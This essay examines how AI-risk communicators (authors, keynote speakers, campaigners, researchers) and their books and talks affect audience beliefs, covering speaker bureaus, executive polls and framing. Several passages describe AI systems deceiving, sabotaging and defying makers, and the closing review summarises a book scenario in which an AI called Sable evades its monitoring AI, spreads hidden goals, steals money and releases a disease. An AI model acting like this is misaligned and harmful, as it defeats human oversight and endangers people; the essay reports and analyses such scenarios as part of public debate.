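# How Talks and Books About AI Risk Shape What Audiences Believe

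## Who tells the public about AI risk, and through which talks and books?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and a small number of computer scientists discussed the idea for decades with little outside notice. Since the mid-2010s, authors, paid speakers, campaigners, film-makers and well-known researchers have presented it to people who do not follow the field, such as conference delegates, company boards, bookshop customers and cinema audiences. It is hard to measure whether this changes what those audiences believe, partly because the communicators have different aims, and partly because beliefs can change in several ways.

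### The argument for worry and the sceptical reply

The argument for worry starts from superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Engineers train modern AI systems, partly by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, rather than writing their goals by hand. A system can learn to produce outputs people like without sharing those people's goals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this point to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton compared the people who might oversee a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. If the system's goals clashed with human ones, its supervisors might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Hinton claims only that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under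 control. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, arguing that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that put them in conflict with humanity, and that humanity would lose.

The main sceptical reply comes from two Princeton computer scientists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did. But they reject treating it as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and they expect its effects to arrive slowly. In UMass Amherst's announcement of a talk, *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption. A laboratory may find a new method in weeks. Turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and persuading hospitals or factories to reorganise around the product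 takes longer still, so on this view people have time to notice failures and repair them. Much of the disagreement is about whether society must adopt an AI system before it can be dangerous. If an AI agent could gather money, computing power and influence by its own actions, slow adoption in hospitals would not protect people from it.

### Four kinds of communicator

Professional speaker-authors, such as Calum Chace, earn much of their living from keynotes, the main talks at conferences and company events. According to Speakers Associates' *Calum Chace*, a profile by an agency that books paid speakers for events, he trained as a BBC journalist, worked as a director at the consultancy KPMG, ran several businesses, and turned to full-time writing and speaking in 2012. He has given over 150 talks in a decade, according to *Calum Chace*, a biography published by the conference organiser Terrapinn.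 He has written a non-fiction book about superintelligence, *Surviving AI*, another about the future of jobs, *The Economic Singularity*, and two thrillers about the first superintelligence, so clients can book him to talk about existential risk, unemployment, or both.

Gerd Leonhard, a Zürich-based futurist who started out as a musician, speaks on the same circuit. On his website he claims a combined audience of more than 3.5 million people in over 70 countries, which outsiders cannot easily check. He also campaigns against building AGI, by which he means generally intelligent digital entities. In *Announcing 2 free Livestream events on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (Leonhard, 2024), he called building it an existential risk that private companies should neither take on nor police themselves. He proposed a non-proliferation agreement like those for nuclear weapons. On a separate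 page, *HALT AGI!*, he urges visitors to sign a statement against superintelligence. Yet his 2026 keynote, in which he offers to confront the "profound risks" of AGI, is subtitled "Why and how the future is better than we think".

Advocates use talks and books for political ends. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, became widely known for criticising social media and now also warns about AI. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) describes him telling a film-maker about friends in the AI risk field who do not expect their children to reach high school. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, presented the book as a "big push to get the world onto a different track" and asked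 sympathisers to order early. His publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the best-seller list, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. This is sensible campaigning, but it means that early sales partly measure how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed, so they are a poor guide to how many other people the book reached or persuaded.

Hinton and Paul Christiano speak as researchers who helped build the technology. Hinton held senior roles at Google and, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), began his advocacy in earnest in 2023, after a highly publicised departure from the private sector. A US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation now supports his safety work at the university. He warns of more than extinction, and in an interview with Goldberg (2026) he also listed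 misuse of AI by criminals and other bad actors, and massive job losses. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, at OpenAI. He later served as technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, and he runs the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

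Christiano's case also shows how much a label can matter. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. When he lectured in Toronto two months later, the organisers billed him as the founder of a research centre. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) introduced him to Newsweek's readers as an OpenAI board member. The two audiences got the same warning from a man described in different ways. A company connection may persuade some people of a speaker's expertise and lead others to suspect a conflict of interest.

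Sceptical authors compete for the same readers. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024 and are expanding their "normal technology" essay into another book. They say over 60,000 researchers, policy makers, journalists and enthusiasts read their newsletter. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more hostile in *The AI Con* (2025), where they treat predictions of extinction as another form of industry hype. A professional keynote speaker also voices scepticism in The Digital Speaker's *AGI Is Coming to Save (or Destroy) Us All*, asking whether AGI is merely extreme automation, dressed up to frighten people into submission.

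These occupations predict people's opinions only loosely, and they also overlap. Chace co-founded the AI safety company Conscium in 2024, Leonhard is a campaigner as well as a performer, and Hinton co-founded the charity that stages the lectures named after him.

### From *Superintelligence* to the Hinton Lectures

Most accounts of the popular literature begin with *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. The reading list in the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* credits it with launching modern concern about AI safety, although the film-maker James Barrat had already published a warning for general readers, *Our Final Invention*, in 2013. Bostrom's book is dense, and it probably influenced the public mostly through readers who went on to give talks and interviews and write their own books. Max Tegmark, a physicist at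 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a more accessible book, *Life 3.0* (2017), with scenarios that range from utopia to extinction.

The tone of public discussion changed in 2023. Hinton left Google that spring, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed an open letter warning of a risk of human extinction. Event organisers and publishers could now cite famous scientists. The Hinton Lectures opened in Toronto in October 2024, and Rickwood (2024), in *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight*, reported that the organisers planned to hold them annually.

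*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed on 16 September 2025 from Little, Brown, a large commercial publisher. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had spent many years writing for a specialist online readership. They kept this book to about 60,000 words and gathered praise from outside the field, including from the actor Stephen Fry. Barrat also published another book on the subject, which Publishers Weekly called a "bleak survey" in *The Intelligence Explosion*. That November the researcher Owain Evans gave the second series of Hinton Lectures. According to *The Hinton Lectures™*, a page by the Global Risk Institute, one of the sponsors, he told a packed theatre about cases of AI systems behaving deceptively and even committing sabotage.

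Film reached people who might never buy such a book. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at Sundance and opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher interviewed Harris and other worried observers, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced AI systems.

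Two books by journalists stand out in the second half of 2026. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* is a history of the race to build superintelligence. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) presented it as a reminder that technology billionaires have been fighting over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* is openly a book of advocacy, subtitled "The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It". On the book's website, Lovely says that choosing between AI as an existing harm and AI as an existential threat is one of the debate's false binaries. For business readers, McKinsey's *10 books, one big question* (2026) covers a broader range of subjects, from the race for superintelligence to everyday life alongside AI, and the first title it highlights is the optimistic *AI for Good*.

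The third Hinton Lectures took place on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. The AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists three evening talks by Christiano, in a downtown theatre and online. The talks were on aligning AI with human intentions, keeping control of AI that improves itself, and international governance. The sponsors included the insurer Manulife and the telecoms company TELUS, and an executive from each sat on the second night's panel, so the audience included at least some business people even though a safety charity ran the event. Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he immediately defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in charge on Earth, where a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective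 as one who tried to stop the US military.

Everyone in that theatre must have heard about the subject before. When Roose's book came out, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* described a world already becoming aware of the threat amid many reports of AI agents defying their makers. Bostrom's first readers had no such reports. Beliefs measured after a talk in 2026 therefore also reflect what the audience had read in the news.

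### Five things a talk might change

A talk or a book about AI risk can act on at least five things in the person who hears or reads it.

- Awareness: whether the person has heard of the danger and can say roughly why some people take it seriously.
- Risk estimate, often written p(doom): the probability the person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI.
- Concern: how worried the person says they are when somebody asks.
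- Salience: how highly the person ranks AI risk against other issues, such as housing costs or war.
- Action: what the person then does, for instance signing a statement, giving money, writing to a politician, changing jobs or raising the matter at work.

There is little reason to expect that raising someone's awareness of AI risk, concern about it, or belief in it will also raise the others. Someone with a vague dread from science fiction may hear the real argument for the first time, find it weaker than expected, and lower their estimate of the risk. Someone who already ticks "very concerned" on a survey can't give a higher answer, even if a lecture doubles the probability they have in mind. A vivid talk might also raise concern without changing the estimate, just as many people fear flying even though they know crashes are rare.

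Salience is different again because it is a ranking, so AI can rise only if another issue falls. A listener can leave a talk more worried about AI and still rank it below the rent, and a new war can push AI down the list without making anyone less worried about it.

Whether people act depends on things that have little to do with belief, such as whether there is anything obvious to do, whether it seems likely to help, and what their neighbours or colleagues will think. Soares based his announcement on this gap between belief and action. He wrote that lots of people are alarmed about AI and that many of them are worried about sounding alarmist. He also quoted his colleague Rob Bensinger, who gave two immediate reasons why humanity is racing ahead: too few people know of the danger, and some of those who do are afraid of looking silly if they speak up. If Bensinger is right about the people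 who are afraid of looking silly, another explanation of the argument will not get them to speak up, because they need to see somebody respectable do it first. People can also act without holding the belief, as when someone signs a petition against superintelligence because they fear for their job.

The communicators aim for different outcomes on the list. Speakers Associates promises Chace's clients a more informed position on AI safety and language that leaders can use in board and investor conversations, which amounts to little more than awareness. Tallerico credits Roher with trying to raise awareness and start a conversation more than to reach conclusions. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the danger called for an immediate reaction, not an abstract discussion. On his campaign page, Leonhard asks readers to sign today. A talk that informed every listener without making them more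 worried or giving them anything to do would fit Speakers Associates' description of a good booking, but Soares would have to count it as a failure.

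## What do business audiences hear, and who decides?

Event organisers usually choose the speakers for business audiences. They book months ahead, often through a speakers' bureau, an agency that matches paid speakers with events, and most attendees learn the speaker's name from the programme. Whether executives hear anything about existential risk therefore depends first on which talks organisers are willing to pay for.

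### How an organiser commissions a keynote

The most detailed public figures come from AAE Speakers Bureau, which sells speakers' services. Its *2024 Speaking Industry Benchmark Report* (2024) draws on answers from 340 event organisers and 378 speakers, according to Wagner's *Survey Explores Speaker and Planner Dynamics*. Of the organisers who answered, 92% had worked with a bureau, so they may differ from organisers who book someone they know.

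The process usually starts with a small committee. Of the organisers, 69% chose speakers in a group of two to five, 7% chose alone, and the rest chose in a larger group. A group will tend to settle on somebody no member objects to, which probably makes a speaker whose subject is human extinction less likely to be chosen.

The committee then writes a brief, which sets out who will attend and what the session is for. The Motivational Speakers Agency's *2026 Keynote Speaking Trends Report* (2026), based on 1,568 British events the agency handled, found that 68% of requests began with a business objective, before anyone named a speaker. When AAE asked organisers what they most wanted from a speaker, 67% chose audience engagement, 49% education and 41% staying within budget. Only 16% chose raising awareness of a cause, which is roughly what a campaigner such as Nate Soares offers.

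Next, the bureau proposes speakers. In AAE's survey, 69% of organisers wanted a bureau to offer good value and 58% wanted it to be easy to work with. Two-thirds of the speakers said that finding engagements was among the hardest parts of the job. A speaker who is short of work and relies on a bureau for introductions has good reason to be accommodating.

Wagner gives an average budget of $22,449 for a keynote speaker and an average fee of about $14,000. Speakers earn the fee by turning up and performing well, whatever the listeners do afterwards. When asked what makes them accept an offer, 62% of speakers named their ideal fee and 41% named an event that matched their values.

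In the weeks before the event, organiser and speaker go over the content. AAE Speakers Bureau's *2023 Speaking Industry Benchmark Report* (2023) found that 73% of organisers would consider asking a speaker to tweak a presentation if they thought the speaker's views could polarise the audience. About 96% of speakers would consider agreeing. In the 2024 edition the figures were 76% and 96%. (The text of that edition also says that 27% of organisers would not ask, which cannot be right alongside 76%. Its chart has 24%, and the 27% is left over from the year before.)

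These numbers show less than they seem to. AAE counted "maybe" together with "yes", and the question was hypothetical. The question also did not mention AI, and Wagner took it to be about elections, international conflicts and reproductive rights. The survey did not measure how often organisers make such requests, or what speakers cut when they do. Selection probably matters more than editing, because an organiser who dislikes a speaker's message can book somebody else.

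After the talk, the organiser judges how it went. In AAE's survey, 76% of organisers measured an event's success by attendance, 49% by survey responses and 34% by social media activity. A form filled in right after a talk mostly records whether people enjoyed it. Some organisers also tracked whether attendees or members came back (31%) or whether sales rose (23%), but none of AAE's options covered whether anyone had changed anything at work because of a talk.

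The last step is the repeat booking. BigSpeak, an American speakers' bureau, booked over $48 million of engagements in 2025, and its *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that 78% of its clients booked again. Few conferences want the same keynote two years running, so much of this repeat business will come from clients returning to the bureau for a different speaker. The bureau could lose years of bookings if a talk upsets a client, so it has a reason to recommend safe choices.

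A talk can still be frightening, because engagement tops the organisers' list and machines taking over the world is an engaging subject. One speaker quoted by AAE advised colleagues to plan the audience's "emotional journey" and decide how people should feel when they leave, because facts and dull statistics would not produce that feeling. A speaker who has to grip people and also send them back to work in good spirits will be tempted to scare them and then offer a way out. In the blurb for his main keynote, for example, Leonhard (2026) calls AGI "quite possibly our last invention" and, a few lines later, promises to show the path forward.

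### What the bureaus say clients want

The available figures on demand for AI talks all suggest that it is high, but they come from companies that book speakers and gain from making the subject look popular. In AAE's 2024 survey, AI ranked third among the topics organisers were planning events around, at 36%, behind leadership and diversity. BigSpeak reports that AI was its leading topic of 2025, and its *10 Most-Booked Meeting Topics of Q2 2026* (2026) ranks AI first again, followed by inspiration. The Motivational Speakers Agency says that its AI enquiries rose 237% in a year. *Survey Says* (2026), from the Canadian bureau Speakers.ca, reports that 67% of responding clients named AI and emerging technology as relevant to their audiences, compared with 50% for leadership and change.

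The bureaus also agree that clients want something practical. BigSpeak says that AI led in 2025, "but not in a 'robots will replace us' way", because clients wanted to know how it changes leadership, culture and decisions now. The Motivational Speakers Agency's clients asked how to bring AI into the workplace, how to use it ethically and productively, and what automation does to teams. Talent Bureau, a Canadian agency, goes furthest in *Human-Centric AI Keynotes*, saying that a great AI keynote "guides, reassures, and gives people a way forward" and that planners want a usable plan instead of speculation.

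Talent Bureau's claim that audiences want reassurance deserves some suspicion. Over 45% of the event attendees it surveyed wanted more content about AI, but it gives no figure for how many wanted to be reassured, and the sentence about reassurance introduces four speakers whose talks the agency wants to sell. Talent Bureau also sorts AI talks into productivity, leadership, ethics, the workforce and cybersecurity, so a request for a lecture on superintelligence would be counted under one of those and would not show up separately. The bureaus' figures are good evidence of what bureaus think will sell, but weak evidence that audiences would refuse to hear about catastrophe.

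The pressure on chief executives is a better reason to believe in the demand for practical talks. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), half of the chief executives surveyed thought their job stability depended on integrating AI successfully in 2026. More than half of the other respondents thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy lost the company market share. People under that pressure will want to know what to do by next quarter.

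### Chace and the two singularities

Calum Chace gets boards to hear about existential risk by pairing it with jobs in his keynote, "Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities". Global Speakers Bureau's *Calum Chace keynote speaker* defines the economic singularity as technological unemployment and the technological singularity as the possible creation of a superintelligence. Speakers Associates opens its pitch with the economic singularity, warning boards that few of them have a defensible view of how AI affects the "labour model" behind their profits.

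The talk's description gives the two subjects about equal weight. Its three takeaways are that jobs and safety are different leadership problems, that mass unemployment belongs within a normal planning horizon, and that research on safety, alignment and machine consciousness bears on how a board governs AI. About half of AAE's organisers preferred a talk of 45 minutes to an hour. In a talk of that length, an even split would give superintelligence roughly 20 to 30 minutes. Speakers Associates describes two other talks by Chace, one on digital transformation and one on a jobless future, and neither description mentions superintelligence.

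A talk can also keep a book's title but give less attention to its subject. Chace's book *Surviving AI* is about superintelligence. Oration Speakers, another agency, offers a keynote with the same title, but describes it as an account of what AI is, how fast it is progressing, and what opportunities and risks it brings, "without hype or fear", a phrase the agency repeats in its biography of him. Global Speakers Bureau does list a talk called "Surviving Superintelligence", as one of nine topics that also include healthcare, education and the metaverse.

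According to the advertisements for Chace's talks, listeners learn what to ask about AI spending and how to assess which parts of the workforce automation could affect. They also get a more informed position on superintelligence, but the description includes no steps that would reduce the danger. He may well say more on stage.

His approach is defensible because a board that would never book a lecture on extinction may book one on the future of work and hear about superintelligence in the second half. Audiences evidently remember some of it, because King's College School in Wimbledon wrote of "a real buzz" among its sixth-formers, with conversations about AGI continuing days after his visit. Speakers Associates publishes about fifty testimonials of this kind, and none mentions a decision that anyone took as a result of a talk. Clients call the talks fascinating and thought-provoking and mention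 lively discussions afterwards, and Procter & Gamble marvelled that its senior people stayed to the end.

### Leonhard's AI emergency

Gerd Leonhard's keynotes became more alarming in the autumn of 2026. In August he was advertising "Navigating the Intelligence Revolution" as the number one keynote for the year. *Gerd Leonhard's new 2026 Speaking Topic* (Leonhard, 2026) placed AI in a line of great transformations from the industrial revolutions through the internet. On 28 September he announced a new keynote, "The AI Emergency".

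The announcement *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Insights* (Leonhard, 2026) is mainly about AI agents, systems that take actions on people's behalf instead of only answering questions. Leonhard argues that a mistake by such an agent could spread around the world before anyone understood it, whether the agent had the wrong goals or criminals had hacked it. He adds that the leading laboratories put market dominance ahead of safety, will not regulate themselves, and are speeding towards AGI and AI that improves itself. He thus presents long-term risk as where AI development is heading, but most of his alarm concerns systems that companies are already installing. The announcement also links to an essay on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future by handing it over bit by bit, without a sudden revolt by machines.

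Leonhard hedges more in his text than in his title. He writes that a recent warning from the head of Anthropic about AI's hacking ability is either good theatre, which he calls "doom marketing", or an increasingly realistic existential threat, and he doesn't say which. He also says that nobody can simply forgo the benefits of AI. *Gerd Leonhard on CNNNews18 India* (Leonhard, 2026) summarises a television debate from two weeks earlier, in which he said that he was "not a doomer" and also predicted a disastrous AI event within six to twelve months, such as a market meltdown, an air traffic control crash or a failure of the energy grid. That prediction is unusually specific for a futurist, and anyone can check by September 2027 whether he was right.

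In *Where we stand today and where we must go*, Leonhard (2026) wants a much larger share of investment to go into preparing people for the transition, and calls it the "peak of confusion" to give autonomous agents authority over electric grids, financial systems or weapons. He also campaigns to stop AGI altogether, but is more tentative in front of paying clients. The title slide of *AI Futures* (Leonhard, 2024) has a question mark after "halt AGI", while his campaign page has an exclamation mark. Most of these demands are addressed to governments and AI laboratories, but an executive in the audience could act directly on one of them by keeping agents away from critical systems.

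Leonhard did not make the emergency the subject of every talk. Seven weeks after the announcement, he gave a keynote in Barcelona that *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future* (Leonhard, 2026) presents as a talk about power and work. One of his central arguments was that if AI does the work, citizens must own some of the AI. He concluded that a good future is "very possible" if societies invest equally in technology and humanity. He does not mention extinction in his summary of the talk.

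Chace spends up to half of his best-known talk on superintelligence, but he speaks calmly and gives his listeners nothing to do about it. Leonhard sounds more alarmed, though mostly about nearer dangers, and he asks for large political changes that few of his listeners can bring about. His new keynote is also evidence against the theory that only reassuring talks can succeed in this market. He may have judged that a year of news about misbehaving AI agents had made fear easier to sell, or he may have become more worried himself. Bookings for the new talk would help settle the question, but he has not published any.

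### What executives think about catastrophe

How an audience receives a warning depends partly on what it already believes. The best-known figure for business leaders comes from the Yale CEO Summit of June 2023, an online gathering of more than 250 leaders. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports the answers of 119 chief executives, including those of Walmart and Coca-Cola. It found that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could do so in five. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

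The question was poor because "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, so a chief executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer yes. The reported answers include no option for someone who thought the danger was real but more than ten years away, or for someone who couldn't rule it out but wasn't worried. The poll also came only weeks after the 2023 open letter on extinction, when the idea was getting heavy news coverage.

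Answers to a second question in the same poll show how loosely people held these views. Asked whether the potential catastrophe was overstated, 42% said yes and 58% said no. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the talk of catastrophe was not overstated. Some may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, and others had probably not thought about it for long.

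Nobody seems to have put the extinction question to a comparable group of chief executives since. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024), the organisers' account of the Yale summit a year later, reports no such poll. It instead describes faster checkouts at Kroger and a robot that makes tortilla chips for Chipotle. The closest thing to a follow-up is an undated poll of chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computing. Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* found that few of them worried about AI as an existential threat and that half were only slightly worried about losing control of AI systems. Some 69% were optimistic about AI's effect on humanity in their lifetimes, though most endorsed global efforts to reduce the risks.

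More recent surveys cover AI as a business matter, and their headlines are easy to misread. In February 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 60% of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top concern, up from 53% a quarter earlier. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) noted that the subject led the list for the first time. Inc. Arabia's *60 Percent of CEOs Fear AI More Than War* explains that the executives worried about spending too little on AI and falling behind, or spending too much and wasting the money. In the same survey, the share of chief executives planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%.

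The consulting firm BCG's survey *AI Radar 2026* (2026) has an item that sounds closer to existential risk. Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions worried 41% of respondents, second only to data privacy and cybersecurity at 53%. Those figures had fallen since 2025 by 7 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Executives who chose the first item were most likely thinking of, say, a system that rejects the wrong loan applicants and cannot explain why. *AI's Reality Check* (Groysberg and Abbott, 2026), based on 240 executives' answers in June 2025, likewise concluded that corporate leaders saw AI as an opportunity, not a threat. Both surveys predate the AI incidents that filled the news in the second half of 2026, so executives may be more worried now.

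### Whether a keynote changes what a company does

No study has measured what a keynote about AI risk does to a company's decisions, though one would not be very hard to run. A firm that holds the same conference in a dozen cities could include the talk in six, chosen at random, and check half a year later which offices had restricted what AI agents may do or raised the subject with suppliers. Organisers have a commercial reason to want this kind of evidence, since *Listen, Learn, Lead* (2026), a report by the event software company Bizzabo, says that businesses now expect their events to deliver measurable results. Yet 40% of organisers still have difficulty proving that an event repaid its cost, according to The Motivational Speakers Agency's account of Bizzabo's research. Organisers who struggle to show this are unlikely to know whether a speaker changed a board's mind about superintelligence.

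## How do speakers and authors frame the danger?

Two speakers can give an audience the same facts about AI and leave it with different ideas of what is wrong and what to do. Communication researchers explain this difference by how each speaker frames the subject. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some parts of a subject and making them prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

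His example was American news about the cold war. Reporters identified events such as foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side. One sentence can contain several of these four elements, and a text may not contain them all. For example, Calum Chace's best-known keynote, as his agencies describe it, offers no remedy for superintelligence.

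Entman thought that what a communicator leaves out could matter as much as what they include. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. They tacitly agreed not to propose negotiation, so the idea got little publicity and few people took it up. Similarly, an audience that hears only about ways to make superintelligence safe may never ask whether anyone should build it.

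Entman showed how strong frames can be by citing an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of people when they were told it would save 200, but by 22% when they were told 400 would die. This result is a poor guide to the effect of frames in a talk about AI, because Kahneman and Tversky described identical outcomes in different words, while speakers on AI usually give their audiences different facts. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

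### One claim in three frames

Suppose three speakers accept that companies may build AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that nobody can switch off. This claim does not include a date, a villain or a death toll.

One speaker says, "If anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, we will all die, so governments must stop it now." The speaker predicts human extinction, treats it as nearly certain and proposes a remedy. People could lose control of a system without going extinct, so the speaker also needs to explain why extinction would follow. The speaker doesn't mention any chance of survival or what people would give up by stopping.

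Another speaker treats the same claim as a problem of safety engineering: "AI agents sometimes do things we didn't intend. Aircraft and medicines once failed more often too, and we learned to test them, monitor them and keep backups." This framing adds a record of past success and a list of tasks a company can start right away. It omits the possibility that one failure could be too large to recover from, whereas engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one left most people unharmed.

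The last speaker talks about power: "A handful of companies are racing to build machines they admit they may not control, and nobody voted for this. Make them answer to the public." By naming a culprit and a grievance, the speaker gives people who don't care about computer science a reason to listen, but leaves out the technical difficulty. A publicly owned laboratory using the same training methods could lose control of its system just as easily.

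A speaker who puts the risk at 10% could honestly give the engineering speech or the speech about power, but not the one predicting that everybody will die. The choice of frame therefore depends on the speaker's beliefs as well as on tactics.

### The choices a communicator makes

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a weaker claim than "AI will kill everyone", because its author need not show that anyone will build superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025) quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who doubted that superintelligence was imminent but agreed that releasing one with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. A conditional warning can win support from people who disagree with its author about the pace of progress. However, listeners may forget the condition and remember the warning as a prediction that everyone will die.

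Speakers and authors also choose how certain to sound. Yglesias didn't find it credible that the odds of survival are zero, and Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, would add "probably" to its title. Paul Christiano describes a "high risk" of a takeover, which allows that it might not happen.

Christiano also gave a time limit of three years. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, mentions another dated warning from that autumn, by the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic saying that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A date makes a danger feel urgent and lets people check whether the warning was right. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but fairly adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. In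 their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give no date for superintelligence. This avoids another failed prediction of that kind, but leaves them open to the complaint Albergotti (2025) makes in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that there is really no way to disprove what they say.

Comparisons often suggest a remedy. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can make treaties and inspections seem like the natural response. The 2023 open letter put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that governments should act. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which suggests gradual adjustment.

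In Yudkowsky's best-known comparison, which Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes, people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. The comparison quickly corrects the common misunderstanding that a machine would have to hate people to destroy them. But ants did not design, train or test the builders, so anyone who expects the design, training and testing of AI to go well has no reason to be persuaded by it.

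The name of the technology can also frame the danger. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that whoever wins it, wins. He was describing a prize with a term that campaigners had used for a danger. Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern, whether the speaker fears rogue minds or promises utopia. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would unite several unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. In her view, scientists who speak of thinking machines draw on what their audiences know from science fiction.

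Stories raise the same suspicion. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says that they do not point towards realistic changes in policy. Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, so he is unlikely to be defending the industry. He also accepts that AI systems might hack their way out of the computers that hold them, which is part of the story he criticises. Scenarios help people who cannot see how software could hurt anyone, but each added detail makes a scenario less likely, and readers who reject one detail may reject the argument behind it.

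Speakers must also decide who or what to blame and what to ask of the audience. If they blame poor training methods, listeners may leave the problem to engineers. If they blame competition, listeners may conclude that no single company can stop, and so excuse every company. If they blame executives, listeners have someone to be angry with. The request must fit the cause the speaker has named, and it must be something the audience can do. Audiences can rarely make the changes Gerd Leonhard wants.

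### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the bleakest option on nearly all of these questions. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) carefully explains their argument, which begins with the claim that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do, much as parents cannot tell a baby's character from its DNA.

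Next, the authors argue that a system trained to succeed will behave as though it wants things. They mean this in the modest sense that a chess program "wants" to win because it protects its queen and sets traps. To show how far the system's goals could drift from its training, they point out that evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, yet humans now crave ice cream and use contraception. They think people fighting such a superintelligence would fare like cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.

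*Book Review* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the book it reviews uses an imaginary chatbot called Mink to argue that even someone who expects things to go wrong cannot guess how. Mink's owners train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, which the book presents as a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In other versions it prefers artificial partners, or meaningless strings of text that trigger its reward more strongly than conversation does, and has no use for people at all.

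The extinction scenario takes up the middle of the book. A company called DeepAI trains a system named Sable, which becomes much more capable when it runs on more chips. DeepAI sets it to work on hard mathematics. Sable works out how to hide its plans from a smaller AI that monitors it, and gets its new aims into the version DeepAI sells to the public. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then spreads an infection that seems mild but gives people cancer a month later. Humanity, desperate for cures, gives Sable vast computing power, which it uses to become a true superintelligence that no longer needs anyone.

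Alexander puts his own risk estimate below 25% and recommends the book to ordinary readers, but he disliked the story because each twist gives people a chance to say that it sounds crazy. He objected more seriously to Sable's sudden leap in ability, which depends on an invented technique. Many moderates instead expect numerous competing AIs to improve over years, which would give people time to catch early failures. Alexander says that if the authors think such a leap is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have argued for it at length.

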